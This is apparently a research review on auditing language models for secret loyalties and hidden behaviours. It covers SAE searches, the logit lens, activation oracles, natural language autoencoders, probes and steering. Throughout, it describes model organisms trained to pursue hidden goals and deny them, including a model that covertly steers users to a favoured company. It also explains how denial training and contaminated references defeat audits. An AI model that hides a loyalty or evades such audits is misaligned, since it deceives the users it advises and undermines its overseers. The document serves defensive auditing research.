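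Jiralerspong and Bricken say they expected to find ideological features, though, because Rager and colleagues had already found censorship in a DeepSeek model. Such an expectation makes the right feature much easier to notice among thousands of candidates. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, but it has nothing to do with favouring anyone.

The results also don't prove that the model has a secret loyalty. Anthropic says the method can't determine where a feature came from. A developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have absorbed it from its training text. Even a deliberately trained loyalty would not be secret if the developer was openly following published rules.

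Repeating a state's views is also different from serving its interests. The 30 questions covered subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, but none required Qwen to choose between a Chinese and a Korean supplier or to advise a foreign ministry on a negotiation with Beijing. A model might censor itself about Tiananmen Square and still give impartial advice on both. An auditor could test this by weakening the party feature while the model gives such advice and checking whether the advice changes.

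### A reference that shares the loyalty

Comparing a model with a reference version can miss a loyalty that both share. Suppose that the average activation of a clean model is (1, 1), that an update to its writing style adds (0.5, 0), and that a loyalty to Arden adds (0, 0.3). The updated, loyal model is at (1.5, 1.3). Subtracting the clean model gives (0.5, 0.3), which includes the loyalty. But if the auditor instead subtracts a previous version that was already loyal, at (1, 1.3), the difference is (0.5, 0), which includes only the change in style.

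Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, reports this failure in a related audit, which checks whether somebody has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit works well with a trustworthy reference but misses the alteration if the reference has been altered in the same way. Hurtado concludes that the model's publisher should digitally sign the reference, and that an auditor shouldn't accept whatever version the model's supplier offers.

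Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep signed records of the versions they save during training, along with the data and settings that produced them, so that auditors can detect unauthorised changes between versions. A signature can only show whether a file has changed since the developer signed it, so it wouldn't reveal a loyalty that an employee had added before then.

The possible references have different weaknesses:

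| Reference | When the loyalty cancels out | Main source of harmless differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous release | The previous release already had it | New skills, style and safety training |
| The original model, before training as an assistant | It came from the original training text | All of the training as an assistant |
| Another developer's model | Both models have it | Different training text, languages and design |

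An older reference covers more of the model's history but gives the auditor more changes to sort through. For narrow training, the extra changes may not matter much. Minder and colleagues' agent did about as well as before when they used the original model as the reference for some of their organisms, which meant the comparison also included all the training as an assistant.

Comparing the model with another developer's protects best against a compromised employee, who probably couldn't have altered both. It protects less well against someone who planted text on the public web, since both developers may have trained on it. The other developer's model also differs from the audited one in thousands of harmless ways, as the crosscoder experiments showed. A Chinese model may well have more features for Chinese companies than an American one because its training text mentions them more.

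If the developer has saved many versions of the model, the auditor can compare each with the next. A loyalty should appear as a difference between the versions saved just before and just after somebody added it, which would also narrow down who could be responsible. The auditor would still need an outside reference in case the loyalty was present in the earliest version.

### When the world has changed since the reference

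Even a clean reference from the same developer can mislead the auditor about a particular name. Suppose Arden won several large contracts last year and was often in the news. The new version's training text would mention Arden much more than the old version's did, and Arden might stand out in the comparison for that reason alone.

The auditor can deal with this by using a matched control as well as a reference. Corwin would be a suitable control if its coverage grew by about as much as Arden's. The auditor gives both versions of the model a set of contracts with unfair terms and measures how often each version objects:

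| Supplier in the contract | Old version objects | New version objects | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Corwin | 78% | 74% | −4 points |

The new version objects less often to both suppliers' contracts, but the drop is 26 points larger for Arden. If its objections to Corwin's contracts had also fallen to about 50%, it would be more likely that the update had made the model less critical of contracts in general. If the old version had also objected to only 50% of Arden's contracts, comparing the two versions would have shown no change for Arden, but comparing Arden with Corwin would still have revealed the difference.

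## Reading one model's features and activations without a named candidate

Without a trusted version of the model to compare against, the auditor must search everything the model represents. Finding a feature for Arden proves little, because most models represent well-known companies, and the feature will be active whenever a contract mentions Arden. It would be much more suspicious if the feature were active while the model reviewed a contract between Belmont and Corwin that never mentioned Arden. A model that computes how each decision affects Arden has to represent Arden even then, while an impartial model has little reason to.

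### A search with a sparse autoencoder

An auditor with an SAE for the model can look for such features in seven steps:

1. Write prompts in which the user's interests conflict with somebody else's, such as contracts with unfair terms, supplier rankings and briefings that contain bad news. The prompts should cover many industries and countries. Each needs a neutral twin, for example the same contract with a request to correct the spelling.
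2. Run the model and record which features are active at the end of the question and at each word of the reply. An average over the whole conversation could bury a feature that is active for only a few words.
3. Score the features, so that those active in nearly all text fall to the bottom.
4. Label the high-scoring features by looking at the texts that activate them most.
5. Drop features for grammar, formatting and the subject of the prompt.
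6. Keep features for particular people, organisations or states that are active in conversations where neither the prompt nor the reply mentions them.
7. Check that these features are more active in the prompts with a conflict than in the neutral twins, then repeat the comparison on new prompts.

For the third step, the auditor can use a formula that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted from methods for ranking search results:

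$\text{score}(f) = \left( \dfrac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} a_f(i) \right) \cdot \log \dfrac{1}{d_f}$.

Here $S$ is the set of tokens the auditor has chosen, $a_f(i)$ is the activity of feature $f$ at token $i$, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature for commas with an average activity of 2 would score 2 × ln 5 = 3.2 if it were active on 20% of ordinary tokens. A feature for Arden with an average activity of 0.5 would score 0.5 × ln 10,000 = 4.6 if it were active on one ordinary token in 10,000.

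The numbers in the next table are illustrative. The auditor has 2,000 prompts with their neutral twins and an SAE with 65,536 features.

| Features that remain | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Active in at least one reply | 41,000 |
| High score | 5,000 |
| Not about grammar, formatting or the subject of the prompt | 1,100 |
| About a particular person, organisation or state | 240 |
| Active in at least 20 conversations that don't mention that entity | 31 |
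| More active when interests conflict | 6 |
| Same difference on 2,000 new pairs of prompts | 3 |

Suppose the last three are features for a giant online retailer, the United States and Arden. The retailer's feature is active whenever a contract involves unequal bargaining power, probably because so much writing on the subject uses that company as its example. The feature for the United States is no longer active when the auditor rewrites the unfair clauses without American legal phrases. Arden's feature is active mainly when Corwin is about to win an order. This gives the auditor a name to test against matched controls, but it doesn't prove loyalty, since Arden is Corwin's competitor and an honest adviser might think of it too.

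The auditor needs the new prompts in the last step because, with so many comparisons, some features can pass by luck. If one feature in 20 would pass the comparison with the neutral twins by luck, one or two of the 31 would do so, but the expected number that would also pass on new prompts is below 0.1. Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in 2009 by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, probes and other tools can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. An auditor can guard against this by shuffling the labels "conflict" and "neutral" at random and running the search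 again. If about as many features survive, the original short list is no better than chance.

### What the search can miss

An obscure principal may have no feature of its own. The model's activations could still contain the name, but the SAE would represent them with broader features, such as "engineering firms". The auditor would expect those features in a discussion of machine parts and would drop them in the fifth step. The rest of the information would be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which has no label.

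The SAE may also lack a feature for the loyalty, especially if it was trained on unrelated text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with 52 false beliefs about scoring systems, like the model Kocher and colleagues used to test their method. An SAE trained on generic text had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them, namely that the model exploits known scoring errors. In earlier work, automated investigators succeeded with an SAE trained partly on the documents that taught the model these beliefs, and failed with one trained without them.

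A public SAE trained before the loyalty existed could have the same gap. It would probably have a feature for Arden if Arden is famous, but none for serving Arden. This is a good reason to search for entities in unexpected places rather than for labels that mention loyalty. It's safer still to train a new SAE on the suspect model, using text that includes plenty of contracts, rankings and briefings.

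Labels can be wrong too. A program usually writes them from the texts that activate a feature, which may not reveal how the feature affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the model to write "John" both in a context about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention "John", so an auditor who searched the descriptions for names would have missed it. Cywiński and colleagues found that a list of the words closest to a feature's direction generally helped an auditor more than a written description, so it makes sense to search both.

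### Turning activations into words with the logit lens

The auditor can also read activations without an SAE. Geva and colleagues did this when they converted the activation at a name into a ranking of words, a method that researchers call the logit lens. It applies the model's own last step to an earlier layer:

$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left( W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) \right)$,

where norm rescales the activation, $W_U$ gives each possible token a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens needs no training, labels or suspect. If "Arden" were among the top words at the end of a question about Corwin's contract, the auditor would have a lead.

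The lens can show only single tokens, so names that span several tokens are hard to recognize. If the model splits "Arden" into "Ard" and "en", the auditor will see "Ard" and may think of the Ardennes. Middle layers may also represent words differently from the last layer. A newer method, the J-lens, tries to correct for this by first multiplying the activation by the Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a change at this layer would affect the last one. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, predicts that the J-lens will be a useful but limited way to generate hypotheses during audits.

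### Three secrets

Cywiński and colleagues tested the logit lens and SAEs on models that use a secret but deny knowing it. They used three kinds of secret:

- **A word:** the model gives hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it.
- **An instruction:** the prompt contains an encoded instruction, such as to answer in three sentences, which the model follows without revealing it.
- **The user's gender:** the model answers personal questions as if it knows the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but claims not to know.

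The training data for the word and gender models included ten times as much unrelated chat data as data teaching the secret. In an earlier draft, the models were trained without the chat data, and the white-box tools were unrealistically effective, as Minder and colleagues would have predicted.

A small language model acted as the auditor. It had to guess the secret from one conversation and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for, which is similar to knowing that a model is loyal to some company but not which one.

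In ordinary conversations, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most cases over reading the conversation alone. The same tools didn't help when applied to the original models, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So most of the useful information came from the secret training. However, the output was sometimes ambiguous for the gender models, where a method similar to the logit lens produced words for both genders. An auditor looking at a contract dispute might similarly see the names of both Arden and its competitor.

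Prompting did better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The most effective technique was to write the first words of the model's answer, or of the user's next message, and let the model continue. This revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also improved on the model's plain replies for these two secrets, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

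Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret often isn't in the activations at that moment. A model may likewise deny being loyal to Arden without using that loyalty, so the auditor should record activations while the model is giving advice that the loyalty could affect.

Prompting may not generally be the better tool. Lamerton and Roger also wrote the first words of their models' answers, but this revealed nothing until they knew the principal. The three secrets were relevant to nearly every conversation in which Cywiński and colleagues looked for them, whereas a narrow loyalty is relevant to very few.

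### Activation oracles

With the logit lens, the auditor has to work out what a list of words means. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about activations in plain language. The auditor takes an activation $v$ from the suspect model and writes a question for the oracle that contains a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds $v$ to the activation $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

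$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \dfrac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$.

The oracle then answers as if $v$ were part of its prompt. It learns to do this from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about another conversation's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and predicting the words just before or after a passage. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end chip. All the training activations came from the original model, but the oracle could also interpret activations from fine-tuned versions.

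Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on the three secrets. The oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They equalled or beat the best prompting technique on every secret except the encoded instruction.

An oracle may answer correctly only because it reconstructed the input text from the activations, in which case the auditor could have found the answer by reading the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food and other details. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training, and the one for Claude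 Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So oracles can read some facts that exist only in the weights, but most of their answers in this test were wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several improvements, including giving the oracle activations from several layers and training it on text that the model itself wrote.

Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle will often answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. Leading questions are therefore risky. An auditor who asks whether the model is thinking about Arden has already given the oracle the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An auditor with no candidate should ask an open question, such as whose interests are relevant, and ask the same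 question about activations from the neutral twins.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. It consists of two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

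$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \right]$,

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalisers began producing garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first gave both copies ordinary fine-tuning on summaries written by another model, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after fine-tuning on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

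Their most relevant example for an open search began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about Russian, but the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned it long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They guessed that the training data paired translated English questions with untranslated answers, and later found such data. The auditor hopes to find the same pattern with Arden, in which the model represents something that the text gives it little reason to represent.

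The descriptions also contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how to recognise them by checking statements about the text that the model had just read:

- Statements about the theme of a text were true more often than statements about names, quotations or other details. Given a passage on Korean history, a description might correctly mention the dynasty but cite a historical record that the passage never mentions.
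- Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's poem changed to match about half the time. To test for a hidden code between the two copies, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

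Names are among the less reliable parts of a description, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a principal. A phrase like "a large supplier's interests" is probably a better guide than a single mention of Arden. It would help to count names over thousands of descriptions and compare the counts with those from the neutral twins. The checks also concern statements about the text, which the researchers could verify, but nobody can verify a description of the model's motives in the same way.

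Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

### Hidden behaviours and training to deny them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on the version of Haiku 3.5 with false beliefs about scoring systems. They gave the model nine prompts, ranging from a question about its hidden goal to a request for an omelette recipe, and used the NLA to describe the activation just before each reply. As the NLA's training progressed, its descriptions generally mentioned the scoring errors more often, and some named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about them. The study never appeared in the NLA's own training text, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the suspect model, so their weights already contained the information.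 An automated investigator with the NLA could identify the reason for the model's odd behaviour without seeing any of the model's training data.

What the NLAs described depended heavily on the layer. An NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model described the scoring errors, while another, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned specific biases but not the reason behind them. An auditor with only one NLA might choose the wrong layer without ever finding out.

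A separate experiment used AuditBench, a set of 84 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 14 hidden behaviours among them, one of which is a secret loyalty. A third of the models had no training to deny their behaviour, and the rest had either a weaker or a stronger kind. The experimenter gave descriptions from an NLA to a classifier that had the list of possible behaviours. With the descriptions that had led to the worst reconstructions, the classifier scored 0.40 for models without denial training, 0.31 for those with the weaker kind and zero for those with the stronger kind. With randomly chosen descriptions, the score still fell by 93% under the stronger kind. Longer conversations recovered a little of the signal, with a score of 0.08.

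The experiment was small, with five runs for each model, and the classifier couldn't ask the model follow-up questions. But the classifier had a list of answers to choose from, which a real auditor would not. A secretly loyal model would very likely have been trained to deny its loyalty, so an NLA's failure to find a loyalty is weak evidence that the model has none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor, even though other tools can detect it. An NLA made from copies of that model might be unable to describe it either.

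### Reading single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that auditors may not need a second network. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by a number that depends on the text. Most researchers had considered neurons too muddled to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed this in October. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

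Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues showed in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model are fairly accurate. Given a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

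If this holds up, the search over entities gets simpler, because the neurons are part of the suspect model as it is now and can't be out of date as an SAE can. The auditor could list every neuron that pushes the model to write the name of a person, company or state, then look for those that are active when the text doesn't mention that entity. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. An auditor could do this for a suspicious neuron to learn which situations it responds to most strongly.

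A name could still mislead the auditor, because it can belong to two unrelated subjects, as the neuron for "John" shows. A neuron that adds "Arden" might have more to do with Shakespeare's forest than with machine parts. A small company may also share its neurons with many similar companies. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the auditor should expect a loyalty to involve a group of neurons instead of one.

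The evidence that few neurons matter is also of little use for judging rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations for each token, and the model's errors in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. But a loyalty that affects one conversation in a thousand would hardly change that average, so it could depend on the activations that were switched off. Large models also have many strong activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest does, but about twenty times as many neurons in total.

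In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but their method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. An auditor without a trusted original would have to rely on labels and on the contrast between prompts. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to the leading companies' models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) considers it unknown whether the techniques work on models whose designs are not public, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

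## Testing named candidates with probes and steering

A successful open search gives the auditor a few names, perhaps including Arden, to test alongside the highest-priority candidates. For each name, the auditor needs to find out whether the model treats it differently from comparable names, and whether the part of the activations that differs affects the advice.

### Prompts that differ only in the name

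The auditor writes a few hundred prompts with a blank for the name, then fills the blank with each candidate and each of its matched controls. Betley and colleagues used this design in another of their tests. They showed each model the same social-media post, tagging one of six AI companies or none, and compared the probabilities it gave that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Some models gave higher probabilities when the post tagged their own maker, but Google's Gemini gave lower ones. The untagged version is worth copying because it helps show whether a gap comes from favour towards one name or disfavour towards the others.

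Controls need to match the candidate on more than fame. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the ten politicians with the most favourable scores were all women, although only about 20% of those tested were women. An auditor who compared a female minister with male controls could easily find favouritism towards her in a model with no hidden loyalty. Among countries, Switzerland and the Scandinavian states scored highest, and authoritarian or war-torn states scored lowest. Companies' scores depended on the task, so the auditor needs several tasks as well as several controls.

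The prompts must also all be in the same language. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how much 14 models favoured China and France. Prompts in Chinese generally made the finished assistants more favourable to China, and the French company Mistral's assistant favoured France only when prompted in French.

### Measuring how far a name stands out

The activation at Arden's name contains all the model's information about Arden, so it is a poor place to look for loyalty. It is better to vary how much Arden has to gain. In the high-stake version of each prompt, the supplier pays any penalty for late delivery itself. In the low-stake version, an insurer pays, so the supplier gains nothing from the cap in clause 9. Belmont loses the same amount in both versions.

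The auditor records the activation $h$ at the end of the question in both versions, and averages the difference over $n$ prompts for each name $e$:

$s_e = \dfrac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h_i^{\text{high}}(e) - h_i^{\text{low}}(e) \right)$.

Facts about Arden's size or punctuality appear in both versions and should mostly cancel. What remains includes the model's representation of the insurer, which should be much the same for every supplier. The auditor therefore subtracts the average of $s$ over the controls:

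$u_e = s_e - \bar{s}_{\text{controls}}$.

The length of $u_e$ measures how far the name stands out. To learn what length is normal, the auditor calculates it for each control in the same way, comparing that control with the others. Suppose the length is 3.1 for Arden, while 20 controls have an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Arden is then almost five standard deviations above the average. The auditor can also divide $u_e$ by its length to get a direction to remove later.

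### LoyalLens and its matched pair of models

2vane released *LoyalLens* in July 2026 to test for loyalty to a named principal. The project trained pairs of small models, one loyal and one control, on identical prompts and almost identical answers. The answers differed only in about 120 tokens, which favoured a fictional principal in the loyal model's data and were neutral in the control model's. A linear probe then separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 100%, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. The result was the same for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion.

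2vane compares this result with the 0% detection rate of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits when the auditor didn't know the principal. The comparison is unfair to the black-box audits because those auditors had to work out whom the model favoured and when, while the probe only had to tell two models apart.

One objection is that any two fine-tuned models may be separable. 2vane replies that nothing except the 120 tokens could have caused the separation. This explains the cause, but it doesn't establish what the probe detects. Changing any 120 tokens would alter the weights slightly, and a probe with over a thousand dimensions might detect the alteration on every prompt, whether or not it related to serving the principal. Training a third model with 120 arbitrary token changes would help to settle this.

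The failure to transfer between principals fits that worry, although it would also occur if the models represented each loyalty separately. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, by xero91, provides ten more pairs for testing this. Their principals are four states, two companies, two ideologies, a political leader and an AI company executive. All ten loyal models show their loyalty through the same kind of slanted framing, so if a probe transferred only between states, the type of principal would be a likely explanation.

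A real auditor has no such control model. To make one, the auditor would have to repeat the suspect model's training without the examples that taught the loyalty, and anyone who could identify those examples would already have found the loyalty. An earlier release is the closest substitute, but it differs from the suspect model in many harmless ways. Comparing names within one model avoids those differences but brings back differences between the names in fame, reputation and politics. With either substitute, the auditor should expect the scores of loyal and innocent cases to overlap.

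### Liking a company and serving it

The more useful part of LoyalLens for an auditor is probably its attempt to separate liking from loyalty. The model chooses between two options, one of which favours the principal, and the auditor fits

$y = \alpha + \beta m + \gamma c$.

Here $y$ is the log-probability of the favourable option minus that of the other option. 2vane calls $\alpha$ valence, meaning how much the model favours the principal regardless of the stakes. The slope $\beta$ measures how much more the model favours the principal as the principal's stake grows, so $m$ must be the size of that stake. The project's overview doesn't define $c$ or its coefficient $\gamma$, but $c$ is plausibly the loss to the user and $\gamma$ the weight the model gives to it. This would explain the name Principal Exchange Rate, because $-\beta/\gamma$ would then be the loss to the user that the model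 accepts for each unit of gain to the principal.

On that reading, suppose an auditor measures gains and losses in units of €100,000 and gets these values of $y$:

| Supplier's gain ($m$) | Belmont's loss ($c$) | Corwin | Arden, if the model only likes it | Arden, if its gain also counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
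| 4 | 2 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

For the last column, the top row gives $\alpha = 1.0$. Raising Arden's gain from 0 to 4 raises $y$ by 2.0, so $\beta = 0.5$. Raising Belmont's loss from 0 to 2 lowers $y$ by 1.6, so $\gamma = -0.8$. The formula then predicts 1.0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 for the bottom row, which matches the observed value. For Corwin, $\alpha$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\gamma$ is again −0.8.

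In the bottom row, where the supplier gains at Belmont's expense, the model picks the favourable option about 80% of the time for Arden and 23% for Corwin. The gap in $y$ is 2.6, of which 0.8 comes from a general preference for Arden and 1.8 from the weight the model gives Arden's gain. The exchange rate is 0.5/0.8, so the model accepts a loss to Belmont of about €62,500 for every €100,000 that Arden gains, compared with about €6,000 for the same gain to Corwin.

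2vane found a pattern like the fourth column. The loyal models liked their principal, but what the principal stood to gain didn't guide their decisions. This may be a result of their training, since a few favourable answers do little to teach a small model when its principal benefits. The pattern also shows why an auditor shouldn't report a high $\alpha$ as a loyalty, since many ordinary models would have a high $\alpha$ for Switzerland without being loyal to it.

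LoyalLens compares the loyal model's estimates with the control model's and checks that shuffling the labels removes the difference. Without a control model, the auditor can subtract Corwin's estimates from Arden's, then repeat this with 20 other suppliers to see how much $\beta$ normally varies.

### Whether the model uses what the probe detects

The standard objection to all of this is that activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B, which they instructed to answer wrongly when judging factual statements as true or false. They took a probe that detects from the activations whether a statement is true. They then ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and, separately, by how strongly a small change in the feature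 would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

They then removed groups of features from the activation:

$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$,

where $S$ is the group, $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Removing 16 features from both rankings reversed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27%. Features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and random features 1%. The probe-only features mainly changed the output of the probe itself.

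The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Tiwari and colleagues started with a probe direction that was already known to affect answers, and even the probe-only features had more effect than random ones. On statements they had not used for the rankings, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. But they seem right that an auditor can't tell from a probe's weights which parts of its direction matter, and has to intervene to find out.

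Their experiment also shows that changing a model's answers doesn't necessarily improve them. In one test, 86 of 90 reversals went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. An auditor who removes a direction and sees the model stop accepting Arden's terms could mistake this for success when the model has in fact become more negative about every contract.

To guard against this, the auditor estimates Arden's direction from half of the prompts, removes it while the model reviews the other half, and watches both suppliers. A convincing result might look like this:

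| Direction removed | Accepts the unfair cap for Arden | Accepts it for Corwin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 25% |
| Random direction | 59% | 25% |
| Direction of a control supplier, found the same way | 57% | 26% |
| Arden's direction | 31% | 24% |

Most of the gap disappears, and only for Arden. The auditor should also check that the model still writes sensible reviews and answers factual questions about Arden correctly. If it can no longer identify Arden's products, the edit may have removed information about the company rather than the favouritism.

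As a further check, the auditor can add the direction to the activations for Corwin's contracts, which should make the model more likely to accept the cap for Corwin. The auditor should add no more of the direction than is found in Arden's activations. If neither edit has an effect, the auditor can try other layers before concluding that the direction is irrelevant.

### Training a probe on a few confirmed cases

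Sometimes the auditor already has a few confirmed cases, such as three contracts where the model plainly put Arden ahead of its user. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether so few are enough to train a probe. They used spam emails and dishonest answers as stand-ins for rare misbehaviour. They trained probes on one to ten of these examples, plus either an equal number of normal examples or a large number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

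The extra normal examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 5 percentage points on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost vanished. Doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many generated examples as real ones made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Probes tended to need fewer examples on larger models.

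Because ordinary contract reviews are easy to collect, this helps an auditor with three confirmed cases, though it is less helpful to one with none. Spam is also a much simpler concept than favouritism. The three contracts may have something irrelevant in common, such as all being for bearings, so the auditor should include ordinary reviews of bearings contracts, and ordinary reviews that mention Arden, among the normal examples.

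### Asking about each candidate and testing the denial

An auditor can get through a long list of candidates more quickly by asking the model whether it is secretly working for each one. A model with a hidden loyalty will presumably deny it every time, but only the denial about its principal will be a lie. If a probe can detect when the model states something it represents as false, the principal should stand out from the other candidates, which serve as controls.

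This seemed unpromising in June 2026. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 model organisms with secrets such as promoting themselves over rival assistants or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. The models mentioned the secret in their reasoning but denied it in their replies. The table compares these models with models simply told to lie. It gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so chance is 50%.

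| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 85% | 52% |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |

A language model that read the reasoning reached 82% on the trained models, but partly because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly reveal the secret. They also found little evidence that earlier model organisms believed the opposite of what they said, and there is no lie to detect if a model has merely learned to produce a denial.

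The probes failed partly because Cooney and colleagues had used ordinary conversations to set the thresholds for calling something a lie. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was still 75% for both probes on the trained models. An auditor with a list of names can compare the denials with each other, so AUROC is the more relevant measure.

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues did much better on seven of the same kinds of model in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant had said something it had reason to know was false. Their main probe was a small network that examined six layers and every token of the last exchange. They asked each model about its own secret and about secrets it didn't have, hid its reasoning, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The score was the probe's output for the answer "Yes"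 minus its output for "No".

They also added an eighth model, which comes closest to having a secret loyalty. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer and the user asks about computer chips, the model steers them towards renting from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe distinguished the model's false denials from its honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%, and detected 94% of the lies at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest denials. It also distinguished this model's denial about Bird Labs from the same denial by a model with no such goal, so the probe wasn't just responding to the company's name.

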